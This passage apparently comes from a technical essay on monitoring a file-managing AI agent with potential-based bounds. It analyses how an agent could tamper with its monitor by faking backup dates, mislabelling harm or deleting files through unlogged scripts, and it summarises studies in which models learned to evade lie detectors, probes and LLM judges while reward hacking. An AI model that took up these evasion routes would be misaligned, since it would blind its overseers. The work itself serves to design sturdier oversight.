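The bounds and tests so far assume that the monitor's readings are accurate. A real monitor works from logs, permission tables and backup indexes, and an agent that manages files can change all of these. An agent that clears old logs to free up space may also delete the record of its own mistakes, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

The file agent can affect the monitor through three channels:

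- **The inputs to the potential.** The agent changes the date on an old backup, so a folder looks protected and the potential reads 0.1 instead of 0.9.
- **The harm signal.** The agent labels an unauthorised deletion as authorised, so c is 0 instead of 1.
- **The record of steps.** The agent deletes files through a script that the company's software does not log, so the monitor receives no data about the step at all.

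### A false potential

From here on, let Φ be the *observed potential*, the number the monitor actually calculates. If the harm signal is truthful and the harm condition holds for the observed potential, average harm is still at most b + B/T, however much the agent manipulates the potential. The telescoping proof requires the potential to lie between 0 and B, but it doesn't require a high potential to mean danger. The agent can make room for extra harm by faking a fall in the potential, but only until the potential reaches 0. To fake another fall, it must first let the potential rise, and the condition limits a rise as strictly as it limits harm. With B = 1, faking makes room for one extra unit of harm in the whole run, which the bound already includes.

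The condition has to hold for the observed potential, but the developers may have established it only for the true one. Suppose the true potential is 0.9, a faked backup date keeps the observed potential at 0.1, and the agent deletes an unprotected file with probability 0.02 at each step. The expected next observed potential plus the expected harm is then 0.12, which exceeds the current 0.1, so the condition fails unless the slack is at least 0.02. A monitor can detect this violation because the harm signal is accurate.

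The agent could still disrupt the test by making the observed potential swing up and down. With a bet of 1, a rise of 0.5 in the potential multiplies the evidence M by about 1.5, and a fall of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.5. After both, the potential is back where it began, but M has lost about a quarter of its value. If this happened every 20 steps, M would shrink under a constant bet even while the agent did harm on 1% of steps.

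The developers can avoid this by leaving the potential out of the test. From any point in the run, the expected harm over the next 1,000 steps is at most B + 1,000b, which is 2 when b = 0.001. A monitor can therefore treat every 1,000 steps as one round, count the harms S in that round, and multiply M by 1 + w(S − 2), where the bet w is at most 1/2. An agent that does harm on 1% of steps causes about ten harms per round, so a bet of 0.25 roughly triples M each round. The alarm then typically comes after 3,000 steps, compared with 213 in the earlier test, but the agent cannot delay it further by manipulating the potential.

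### Hidden harm and missing steps

Hidden harm weakens the bound directly. If the agent hides a fraction q of the expected harm, the signal contains only the remaining 1 − q. The telescoping sum limits the harm in the signal to b + B/T per step, so

average true harm ≤ (b + B/T)/(1 − q).

With q = 0.9, the earlier bound of 0.0011 for 10,000 steps becomes 0.011. If the agent hides everything, there is no bound.

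Now suppose that the harm signal is truthful whenever a step is on record, but that a fraction u of the steps is missing. If the monitor compares each recorded potential with the next recorded one, a rise during a gap still counts once the record resumes. The harm during the gap does not. Recorded harm is at most B + b(1 − u)T in expectation, and each missing step can add up to 1, which gives

average true harm ≤ u + (1 − u)b + B/T.

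| What the agent hides | Bound per step | Bound on expected harms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the true potential | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 50% of harm | 0.0022 | 22 |
| 90% of harm | 0.011 | 110 |
| 99% of harm | 0.11 | 1,100 |
| 1% of steps | 0.0111 | 111 |
| 10% of steps | 0.101 | 1,010 |

Failing to log 1% of steps weakens the bound about as much as hiding 90% of the harm, because the agent could do harm on every unlogged step. These steps would account for 100 of the 111 harms.

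The effect of a missing record also depends on how people interpret it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses agents that learn from the ratings of people who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages away from the log. A log without errors could mean that the assistant did nothing, or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the message. If the evaluators assume it did nothing, the assistant learns to hide errors. In a second example, it learns to fill the log with needless detail. Lang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when the highest-rated policy is not the best one, it inflates the evaluators' opinion of its work, sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or does both.

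Developers can instead assume the worst and have the monitor count each missing step as a harm of 1. If the file system numbers every operation, the monitor can detect missing steps from gaps in the numbers. The signal then never understates the harm on a missing step, so the bound returns to 0.0011 if the condition still holds. This requires a counter that the agent cannot change, and the monitor will sometimes count a harmless logging failure as a disaster.

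### Unsafe states that look safe

The limit on the chance of *ever* losing the company's only archive is more fragile, because the potential itself has to identify the unsafe states. Suppose the observed potential is a supermartingale and never understates the true potential by more than e. The true potential is at least L in every unsafe state, so the observed one is at least L − e there. By Ville's inequality,

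chance of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ Φ₀/(L − e).

With Φ₀ = 0.02 and L = 1, the limit is 2.2% for an error e of 0.1, 4% for 0.5, 20% for 0.9 and 100% for 0.98. Once e reaches L, an unsafe state may have an observed potential of 0, and the inequality no longer gives any limit. An agent that fully controls the monitor's inputs can cause an error this large.

A reliable check on the archive would solve this problem. If a separate machine tests whether the archive still exists, the developers can set the observed potential to 1 whenever the archive is missing. Every unsafe state then has a potential of at least L, and the limit is 2% again, provided that the corrected potential satisfies the drift condition. If the agent fakes a low potential beforehand, it only makes the condition harder to satisfy. For example, if the potential is observed as 0 while the agent has a 1% chance of destroying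 the archive, the potential's expected rise is 0.01, which violates the condition when the slack is zero.

### Sensors that are wrong or under attack

Control engineers have studied both accidental errors and deliberate attacks. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) addresses accidental errors in machines that estimate their state from data such as camera images. It assumes that engineers know the largest possible error but not the error in a particular estimate. The controller must then satisfy a stricter version of the usual barrier condition, with an extra margin proportional to the largest possible error. The margin also grows with the strength of the control input, because a strong input can be dangerous if the machine is not where it seems to be. The paper demonstrates the method on a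 simulated Segway.

A similar margin would make the limit useless for the file agent. If each reading can be off by 0.01 in either direction, the true potential could rise by 0.02 more than the observed one on any step. Treating this as slack would add 200 to a limit on probability over 10,000 steps. Applying the drift condition directly to the observed potential works much better. The error then matters only when the agent reaches an unsafe state, and the limit rises from 2% to 0.02/0.99, or 2.02%, however long the run lasts.

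Neither approach helps if somebody can set a sensor's reading to any value. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) cites reports of such *false-data injection* attacks on power systems and drones. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proposed an efficient algorithm for estimating a linear system's state when an attacker has corrupted some of its sensors. Whether it works depends on how many sensors the attacker controls. If two sensors measure the same thing and disagree, nobody can tell which one is false, but if there are three and at most one is corrupted, the two that agree must be right.

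Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) give the general rule for linear systems in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. If an attacker controls up to s sensors, engineers can be sure of recovering the state only if they could still determine it after removing any 2s sensors. The number is 2s because two candidate states may both fit the readings, each with a different set of s sensors compromised, so engineers can use only the sensors outside both sets to distinguish them. If engineers could still determine the state after removing any s sensors, but not any 2s, a finite number of states remain possible. Tan and colleagues then look for an action that satisfies the barrier condition in all of them.

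The file agent's developers have an easier task, because the limit on the chance of harm fails only if the potential reads too low. They could calculate the potential from two separate sources, such as the backup server's index and the storage provider's inventory, and use the higher value. If the agent can corrupt at most one source, the result is never lower than the uncorrupted reading. But one faulty source that reads too high could stop the agent unnecessarily. With three sources, the developers could use the middle value, which stays within the range of the correct readings as long as at most one source is wrong.

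The limit on how many sources the agent can corrupt is hard to justify. If one administrator's password opens all three systems, an agent that finds the password controls all three. Tan and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot switch to different sensors during the run, as does *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025). This assumption is questionable for an agent whose permissions and skills change from week to week.

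### When tampering pays

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask when an idealised agent would use a *delusion box*, a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argue that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward on every step, at the latest once it thought the probability that the box existed was above 1/(2 − r). Here r is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. For r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that seek a fixed goal or try to predict their observations would use the box too. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on it, because it would learn nothing new about the world from fake observations.

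An agent has a reason not to falsify its own observations, since it may need accurate ones to do anything else. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this reason disappears when the agent and its reward function use different observations. The file agent and its monitor also use different observations, so the agent can falsify the backup index that the monitor reads and still know which files have backups.

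Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent could likewise tamper with a monitor by changing the program that calculates Φ or the data that program reads. Everitt and colleagues describe several designs that remove the incentive to tamper. One bases the reward on the full history of actions and observations, so that it can take tampering into account. The developers could base the potential on this history too, for example by raising it whenever the agent edits the backup index and keeping it high until a person has checked the change. Another design relies on a quantity that the agent cannot influence.

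In their framework, an agent has a reason to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. If an alarm never affects the agent's reward, the agent has no such reason to avoid it. But alarms usually do affect reward, even if nobody intended them to. When an alarm stops the file agent halfway through a task, the agent loses the approval it would have earned by finishing. If the developers then train on that run, they in effect penalise the agent for triggering the alarm.

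### Rewarding the potential and penalising alarms

Developers who want a safer agent may be tempted to deliberately add the monitor's output to the agent's training signal. They can do this without changing which policy is best if the extra reward on each step is the change in some potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which studies *reward shaping*, in which developers add extra rewards to guide a learner. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment.

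Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the theorem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 and moves away earn no bonus, moving forwards and then back gains 1 point overall, so the bicycle can do better by circling forever. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle similarly circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If each move away from the goal also costs 3 points, the bonuses cancel and circling no longer gains points.

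For the file agent, the extra reward would be Φₜ − Φₜ₊₁, which is positive when the potential falls and negative when it rises. Over a task, these rewards telescope to Φ₀ − Φ_T. If the developers fix Φ_T in advance, the total is the same whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing overall by faking the potential along the way. If they do not fix it, the agent can gain up to B by faking a low value at the end. With a *discount factor* γ, which makes later rewards count for less, the extra reward becomes Φₜ − γΦₜ₊₁. Its discounted sum over an endless run is Φ₀, because the potential is bounded and the discounted final term vanishes.

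For the same reason, shaping cannot make the best policy safer. If the file agent earns the most reward by deleting files without permission, it still will after shaping. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. This head start can reduce harm while the agent is still learning, but it may not affect what the agent eventually learns.

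A penalty for alarms, by contrast, can change the best policy, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the file agent earns 0.6 for doing a job carefully and 1 for a shortcut that deletes files, with a penalty of 2 for an alarm. If the monitor catches the shortcut 90% of the time, the shortcut is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average, and the careful method is better. But if the agent discovers a version of the shortcut that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that version is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the best policy is to delete files in a way that usually escapes detection.

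### What trained models do

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a similar incentive on language models. They built a data set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A truthful answer scored 1, an undetected lie scored 2, and a detected lie scored −1. If the detector misses lies at random, lying scores higher on average than telling the truth only when the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The detector caught about 35% of lies even when it flagged almost no truthful answers.

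The outcome depended on the training method. With GRPO, which lets the model try out its own answers, some policies lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. With DPO, which trains the model on a fixed set of answers, policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A model that explores more has more chances to find lies that the detector misses.

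Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found more direct evidence of evasion in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Overwriting it is tampering in the sense used above, since the model corrupts the measurement that decides its reward. The monitors were a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and a larger language model that judged the code. Most runs learned to cheat even though a penalty was added whenever a monitor flagged the trick.

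The model adapted to each monitor. Under the probe, it first used forms of cheating that the probe already missed, and later its internal activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. Under the judge, it made its cheating solutions look more legitimate. Compared with unmonitored runs, the share of these solutions with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

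Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these matched or beat the real monitors, which had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes contain no pattern for the agent to exploit. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform once an agent is learning from it.

They compared penalties with *screening*, which drops flagged runs from the training data. Screening stopped the model from shifting its activations to evade the probe, but it did not stop the cheating, and it had no benefit with the judge. An undetected cheat still earns full reward under screening, so training can reinforce it. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but with the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

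Better designs helped in other settings. In a medical chat environment, the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. A more capable judge, a lower alarm threshold and easier training problems together reduced this behavior to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The experiments used a single small model and known loopholes, so they don't show how often a stronger agent would evade a monitor in ordinary work.

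### Audits, separate sensors and a separate training signal

Random audits, like the simulated monitors, are hard to evade because the agent can't learn which steps will escape them. Suppose that after the agent acts, auditors select each step with probability 0.1 and check it against disk snapshots that the agent can't alter. The monitor then replaces the ordinary harm signal with the audit results, counting each harm found as 10. The average of this signal equals the true expected harm, so the original bound of b + B/T applies again, however much the agent hides from the ordinary logs.

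Relying on audits delays the alarm, however. In the earlier example with a steady potential of 0.1 and harm on 1% of steps, the best bet on the audited signal leads to an alarm after about 2,140 steps instead of 213, plus the auditors' time. The file agent would cause about 21 harms over those steps instead of two. This may be acceptable for files that the company can restore from the snapshots, but the only archive still needs a filter.

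Separate sensors can react immediately, but they need to fail for different reasons to be useful together. Wong and colleagues tested whether three other language models could catch the solutions that had fooled the judge used in training. That judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the others' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, although the model producing the solutions had never trained against them. Adding more judges of the same kind may therefore protect less than their number suggests. An inventory of the files on disk is a better complement to a judge that reads the agent's messages, because it shows that a file is missing however persuasively the agent explains the deletion.

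Keeping the monitor out of the training signal removes the most direct reward for evasion, but it also means not using the monitor's alarms to correct the agent. Training can still make the monitor less effective in other ways. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) tested a monitor that read the written reasoning of models trained on faulty rewards. The monitor failed mainly by missing cases where the models exploited the reward. On coding tasks, its success depended largely on whether the models still wrote out their reasoning or had reduced it to short, uninformative phrases.

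The separation is also hard to maintain. If the file agent's developers train ten versions and release the one with the fewest alarms, they are selecting for low alarm rates even though no alarm entered the reward. Nine versions might occasionally take deletion rights openly, while the tenth takes them through a script that the monitor cannot read and so looks the safest. The developers could reduce this risk by using one monitor to choose between versions and keeping a second, based on different data, that they never use for training or selection. If they retrain the agent every time the second monitor raises an alarm and release whichever version no longer triggers it, they are using that monitor for selection too.

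## Retraining, resets and what the monitor carries over

A new version of the file agent often comes with other changes. On release day, the developers may erase the old version's notes, the installation script may restore deletion rights that an administrator had withdrawn, and the monitor may restart with its evidence M at 1. Each of these is a *reset*, a moment when somebody sets back or replaces the agent's parameters, memory or surroundings, or the monitor's score. The drift condition limits how the potential changes while the agent works, but a reset can change the potential between steps.

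Some resets reduce the damage the agent can do. If the developers use the release to withdraw unneeded deletion rights, for example, the potential falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Other resets leave the agent with a worse starting point, as when the installation script restores old rights and the potential rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The potential can also fall while the agent's rights stay the same, as when the developers replace it with one that scores those rights at 0.1 instead of 0.9.

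### What a reset costs

The bound on average harm came from a telescoping sum, in which the potential at the end of each step cancelled the potential at the start of the next. At a reset these two values differ, so the difference stays in the sum. If there are N resets in T steps, and each raises the potential by at most J on average, then

average expected harm per step ≤ b + (Φ₀ + J·N)/T.

With a slack of 0.001, an initial potential of 1 and 10,000 steps, the bounds per step are as follows.

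| Number of resets | Each raises Φ by at most 0.1 | Each raises Φ by at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000 | 0.0111 | 0.1011 |

An agent can come close to these limits. Suppose every reset raises the potential to 1, and the agent then deletes one file without authorisation, which lowers the potential to 0. The harm condition holds on every step, but each reset leads to one more deletion. With a thousand resets, the agent could do harm on about a tenth of all steps.

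If each reset raises the potential by J and resets come every K steps, they add J/K to the long-run average. The developers retrain the file agent every 1,000 steps, so even resets that raise the potential by 1 add only 0.001, which is equal to the slack. If they retrained it every 50 steps, they would have to keep each rise to 0.05 or less to add no more than 0.001.

Repairs lower the bound on expected harms. For example, if ten resets each lower the potential by 0.5 on average, the bound for 10,000 steps falls from 11 to 6. The slack allows a total of 10 units of harm or rising potential over the run. When the potential rises and a repair then lowers it, the rise has used up part of that allowance without any harm occurring.

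The same formula would subtract a fall that comes only from switching to the new potential, which is correct if the new potential satisfies the harm condition. But if the new potential stays at 0.1 while the agent deletes unprotected files on 2% of steps, the condition fails, as it did with the faked backup date, and the reduced bound is invalid. To catch this, the developers can recalculate the old potential just after the reset. If it is still 0.9, the agent's surroundings have not become safer, and the developers need separate evidence that the new version is less dangerous before they rely on the reduced bound.

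### Fifty chances of losing the archive

Resets matter more for a disaster that must never happen. With zero slack and L = 1, a potential that starts at 0.02 limits the chance of ever losing the company's only archive to 2%. If N resets each raise the potential by at most J, the limit becomes (Φ₀ + J·N)/L. Over 50 periods, if the potential falls to 0 in each period and is reset to 0.02 before the next, the 49 resets add 0.98 and the limit rises to 100%.

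If each period has an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty periods is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. To keep the total below 3%, the developers would have to limit the risk in each period to 0.06%. The risks would accumulate less if they had a common cause. For example, the 2% might be the chance that one password opens both the archive and its backup. If all fifty versions have the same password, and the first would already have misused it, the total risk is still 2%.

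The developers can also avoid most of the added risk by carrying over the agent's state instead of resetting it. If the old version ends with a potential of 0.005 and the new one keeps the same permissions and pending requests, the potential may not rise at all. The original 2% bound then covers both versions, provided the new one also satisfies the drift condition. The potential rises to 0.02 only if the installation script restores something to the agent, such as standard permissions, and the developers can change the script to prevent this.

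### Leaving enough time between versions

Control engineers faced a similar problem with switched systems. When a system has no common Lyapunov function, each rule of motion can have its own, and engineers have to control how the values of these functions change at the switches.

Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gave conditions under which a system that switches among finitely many rules stays near a target if it starts near enough to it. Each rule has its own function, and all the functions have their lowest value at the target. A rule's function must fall while that rule is active, and whenever the system returns to the rule, the function must be lower than when the system last left that rule. The function may rise while other rules are active.

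The condition fails for the earlier pair of rules, which were safe alone but not in alternation. Rule A replaces (x, y) with (2y, 0), and the function x² + 5y² falls whenever A acts. The system leaves A at (2, 0), where the function is 4. After one use of rule B, it returns to A at (0, 4), where the function has risen to 80.

Branicky's condition would help the file agent's developers if they alternated between two fixed versions, such as a fast one by day and a careful one by night. It doesn't help with a stream of new versions, because the system never returns to an old version and so has no earlier value to compare with. Each new version's potential could start higher than the previous version's did.

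Another approach is to wait long enough between switches for the potential to recover. Engineers call this wait the *dwell time*. Suppose every switch multiplies the potential by at most 4, and the potential then falls by 2% per step. After k steps, the combined factor is 4 × 0.98ᵏ, which is 1.46 for 50 steps, 0.99 for 69 and 0.53 for 100. The potential can grow from one switch to the next if this factor is above 1, so the switches must be at least 69 steps apart. In general, the gap must exceed ln(μ) divided by the rate of decay, where μ is the largest factor by which a switch can multiply the potential. With a common Lyapunov function, μ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so no gap is necessary. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Hafstein and Tanwani, 2023) sets out this condition for linear systems and gives a computer search for functions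 that make the necessary gap as short as possible.

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that the gap only has to be long enough on average. They limit the number of switches in any interval to

N₀ + (length of the interval)/(average dwell time),

where N₀, the *chatter bound*, allows for occasional bursts. They prove that if a family of linear systems is stable under each rule, with a common minimum rate of decay, some average dwell time keeps the system stable for every chatter bound. This is useful because a fixed minimum gap can be dangerous. It forces the system to keep a bad controller until the time is up, and some nonlinear systems can grow without limit before then. The file agent's developers would likewise want to withdraw a dangerous version at once, even if they had released it ten steps ago.

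*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a gap between switches keeps a system stable as a fixed minimum but is too short as an average. The formula with ln(μ) avoids this problem because it also holds for averages, but developers can't assume that a minimum that worked in tests will also work as an average.

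The potential can reach a high peak even if it is stable in the long run. Three releases in quick succession could multiply the file agent's potential by 64, from 0.01 to 0.64, and the agent might do harm before the potential fell again. Slack also keeps the potential from falling to 0. If the expected next potential is at most 0.98Φ + 0.001, the potential settles at no more than 0.05 on average. A retraining that multiplies it by 4 then raises it to 0.2. The potential has time to recover if retrainings are 1,000 steps apart, but if they are 100 steps apart, the peaks settle at about 0.37.

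Hespanha and Morse also describe a rule that slows switching. A supervisor keeps a running error score for every candidate controller and replaces the current one only when another's score is lower by a set margin. This prevents noise from causing repeated switching between nearly equal candidates. For m candidates, a margin h and old errors that lose weight at a rate r, their analysis gives an average dwell time of ln(1 + h)/(rm). If the formula applied to four versions of the file agent, with r = 0.001 per step, a 10% margin would give an average of only about 24 steps between switches. An average of 69 steps would require a margin of about 32%.

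These results require a limit on how much a switch can multiply the potential, and the file agent may not have such a limit. Suppose the old version never ran scripts, so its potential was 0 when it had access to a dangerous one. If the new version runs scripts, its potential in the same situation might be 0.3, and multiplying 0 by any factor cannot give 0.3. This does not happen at the target in control problems, because every function is zero there. The additive term J still works for the file agent, since a bounded potential can never rise by more than B.

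### What happens to the evidence

The monitor's score needs separate treatment because resetting it doesn't change how safe the agent is. Cao and colleagues start every episode with M = 1 and update the policy and the potential only between episodes. The false-alarm limit then applies to each episode separately, which suits a robot that repeats a short task.

Resetting the evidence at each retraining can hide a slow violation. Suppose the file agent's potential stays at 0.1, the slack is 0.001, and the agent does harm on 0.2% of steps, twice what the slack allows. With the best constant bet, which is about 1, M typically takes about 7,700 steps to reach 20. If the agent is retrained every 1,000 steps and M resets to 1 each time, the monitor has about a 2% chance of raising an alarm on each version. Over ten versions, the chance is still only about one in six.

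The developers can instead carry M over by placing no bet on the reset. A bet of 0 is always allowed and multiplies M by 1, so the jump in the potential doesn't change M. M remains a supermartingale if the drift condition holds on all the other steps, and a single limit of 5% covers the whole series of versions.

Developers must declare a reset before the monitor receives the new potential. If they could declare it afterwards, they might cancel a bet that had lost, which would raise M and could cause false alarms, or one that had won, which would hide a real violation. A fixed release schedule prevents both problems.

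The bound must still include J, the rise in potential at a jump, even when the test leaves the jump out. The developers should therefore calculate the potential immediately before and after every reset and keep a running total of the rises. This requires no betting because they can measure both values directly.

An alarm from a carried-over score can also mislead developers about which version is at fault. If M rises to 15 under the third version and passes 20 under the fourth, the alarm is evidence that at least one of the versions so far violated the condition, but most of that evidence comes from the third. The developers could reserve part of the score's starting value to start a new score at each retraining, as Giacobbe and colleagues do at regular intervals. The old score would keep accumulating evidence of a slow violation, and the new one would show how the current version behaves.

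If the monitor has to restart, the developers can divide the false-alarm rate among the versions. If they don't, ten versions monitored at 5% each could produce at least one false alarm in 40% of deployments, assuming the false alarms are independent. Cao and colleagues suggest, as one option, giving version number r a rate of α/2ʳ. These rates add up to no more than α however many versions there are, but the alarm threshold doubles with each version. For α = 0.05, it is 40 for the first version and 20,480 for the tenth.

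A gentler division gives version r a rate of α/(r(r + 1)), and these rates also add up to no more than α. The table shows the typical delay in the earlier example, where the agent did harm on 1% of steps and a monitor with the full α needed about 213 steps.

| Version | Threshold with α/2ʳ | Typical delay | Threshold with α/(r(r + 1)) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 260 steps | 40 | 260 steps |
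| 10 | 20,480 | 710 steps | 2,200 | 550 steps |
| 20 | about 21 million | 1,200 steps | 8,400 | 640 steps |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³¹ | 5,100 steps | 202,000 | 870 steps |

With repeated halving, the twentieth version would typically be replaced before the monitor had enough evidence against it. The gentler division still works for the hundredth version, though it takes four times as long as the undivided monitor. Both are worse than carrying the evidence over, so I would restart the score only after an alarm, once the developers have found and fixed the cause.

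### Retraining on data that the agent has shaped

The file agent's developers retrain it on users' reactions, which partly depend on how the previous version behaved. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this feedback. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the outcomes, the new model changes the outcomes again.

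Suppose the file agent deletes files without asking on a fraction θ of unclear requests. Users who often see this get used to it and come to approve of it on a fraction 0.2 + 0.6θ of these requests. Each retraining sets θ to the fraction that users approved. Starting from 0.1, θ goes to 0.26, 0.356, 0.414, 0.448 and 0.469, and gradually approaches 0.5. Retraining at 0.5 would return the same agent, so 0.5 is a *stable point*.

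Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.6, so about 8% of it is left after five rounds. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general result of this type. They assume that the training loss is smooth, that it curves upwards everywhere at no less than some minimum rate, and that a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data. Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most

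"Performative Prediction" studies models that are retrained repeatedly on data that their own deployment has changed. It shows that retraining converges to a stable model if a certain factor is below 1. This factor is the sensitivity of the data to the model, multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss's slope to the data or the model, and divided by the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this factor.

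If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. The theorem assumes unlimited data. The finite-sample version requires a factor below 0.5, so it would not cover the factor of 0.6, and it guarantees only that retraining reaches a small region around the stable point.

Without these assumptions, retraining may never settle. Suppose users complain that the file agent is slow when it deletes less than half of the time, and complain about lost files otherwise. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues with this structure, retraining moves the model parameter back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. In another of their examples, retraining alternates between two extremes, however weak its effect on the data, because the loss is linear. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes another case with no stable point.

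Neural networks rarely satisfy the curvature assumption, since their loss is usually not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relies instead on convexity in the network's predictions, which most such losses have. It proves that retraining can still converge under a different assumption about how the data respond.

Convergence also limits the expected harm that resets can add. In the example, θ moves by 0.16 at the first retraining, by 0.096 at the second, and by less each time after that, for a total of 0.4. If each retraining raises the potential by no more than it moves θ, an unlimited number of retrainings adds at most 0.4 to the expected total harm, instead of J for every reset.

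### Why convergence is not safety

The file agent converges to deleting without asking on half of all unclear requests, up from a tenth at the start. Suppose one step in ten involves an unclear request, and one in a hundred of these deletions is unauthorised and irreversible. The harm rate then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per step and stays there. The resets add less and less, but the slack has to cover the higher rate for as long as the agent runs.

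A stable point may be poor even by the standard used in training. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining leads to the worst possible model. In their example, with the factor at 0.6, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data take the value z = 0.6θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining treats the data as fixed and sets θ equal to z, which multiplies θ by 0.6, so the model approaches 0. But once the data have responded to the model, the loss is −0.1θ², which is highest at 0.

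Each retraining looks like an improvement on the data available at the time. If θ starts at 1, the data are at 0.6 and the loss is −0.1. Retraining to θ = 0.6 lowers the loss on these data to −0.18. After the new model is released, the data move to 0.36 and its loss rises to −0.036, which is worse than before the retraining. An update gate that tested each version on data collected under the previous one would approve every round.

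This can happen in their example whenever the factor is between 0.5 and 1, where retraining still converges. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and cannot tell whether the ideas would hold up elsewhere. They propose estimating how the model changes the data and accounting for this when choosing the next model. The file agent's developers could, for instance, vary how often the agent asks for confirmation in different departments and measure how users' approval changes.

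Even the best model in this sense minimises only the training loss, which may not include harm. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when developers release it. If one version deletes the only copy of some contracts, restoring the previous version does not recover them, and users may never react as they did before. A drift monitor with an accurate harm signal does not need this assumption, and it can detect excessive harm even at a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model.

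### Incentives across several versions

So far the agent has changed its users by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ask when training will favour a system that changes its own future data. They call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

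A learner that considers only its immediate reward should have no reason to act for a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own past action. Defecting earns half a point more on the current step but loses a full point on the next. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, and agents trained with a simple method almost always did.

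The result changed when the researchers added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although the reward for each step was the same as before. The outer loop copied cooperators because they had higher scores. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the result shows that selection can reward long-term influence that the inner training ignores.

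An outer loop is not always necessary. Without one, agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation appears in the data alongside high rewards.

In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests more, and more quickly. At the same accuracy, they caused larger changes in who used the service. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed the effect, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the opportunity.

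The file agent's developers create an outer loop if they run ten versions side by side and keep the one with the highest approval. Suppose one version gradually accustoms its users to unconfirmed deletions. By the end of the trial, these users approve of almost everything, so the developers select this version, even though its own training rewarded only the current step.

Krueger and colleagues' countermeasure, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence on a copy benefits the next learner there. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the original level, except in some small populations, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation. The developers could rotate their ten versions among departments, but the method assumes that the copies do not affect each other,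 which may not hold because colleagues in different departments talk to each other.

### Can an agent gain from a reset?

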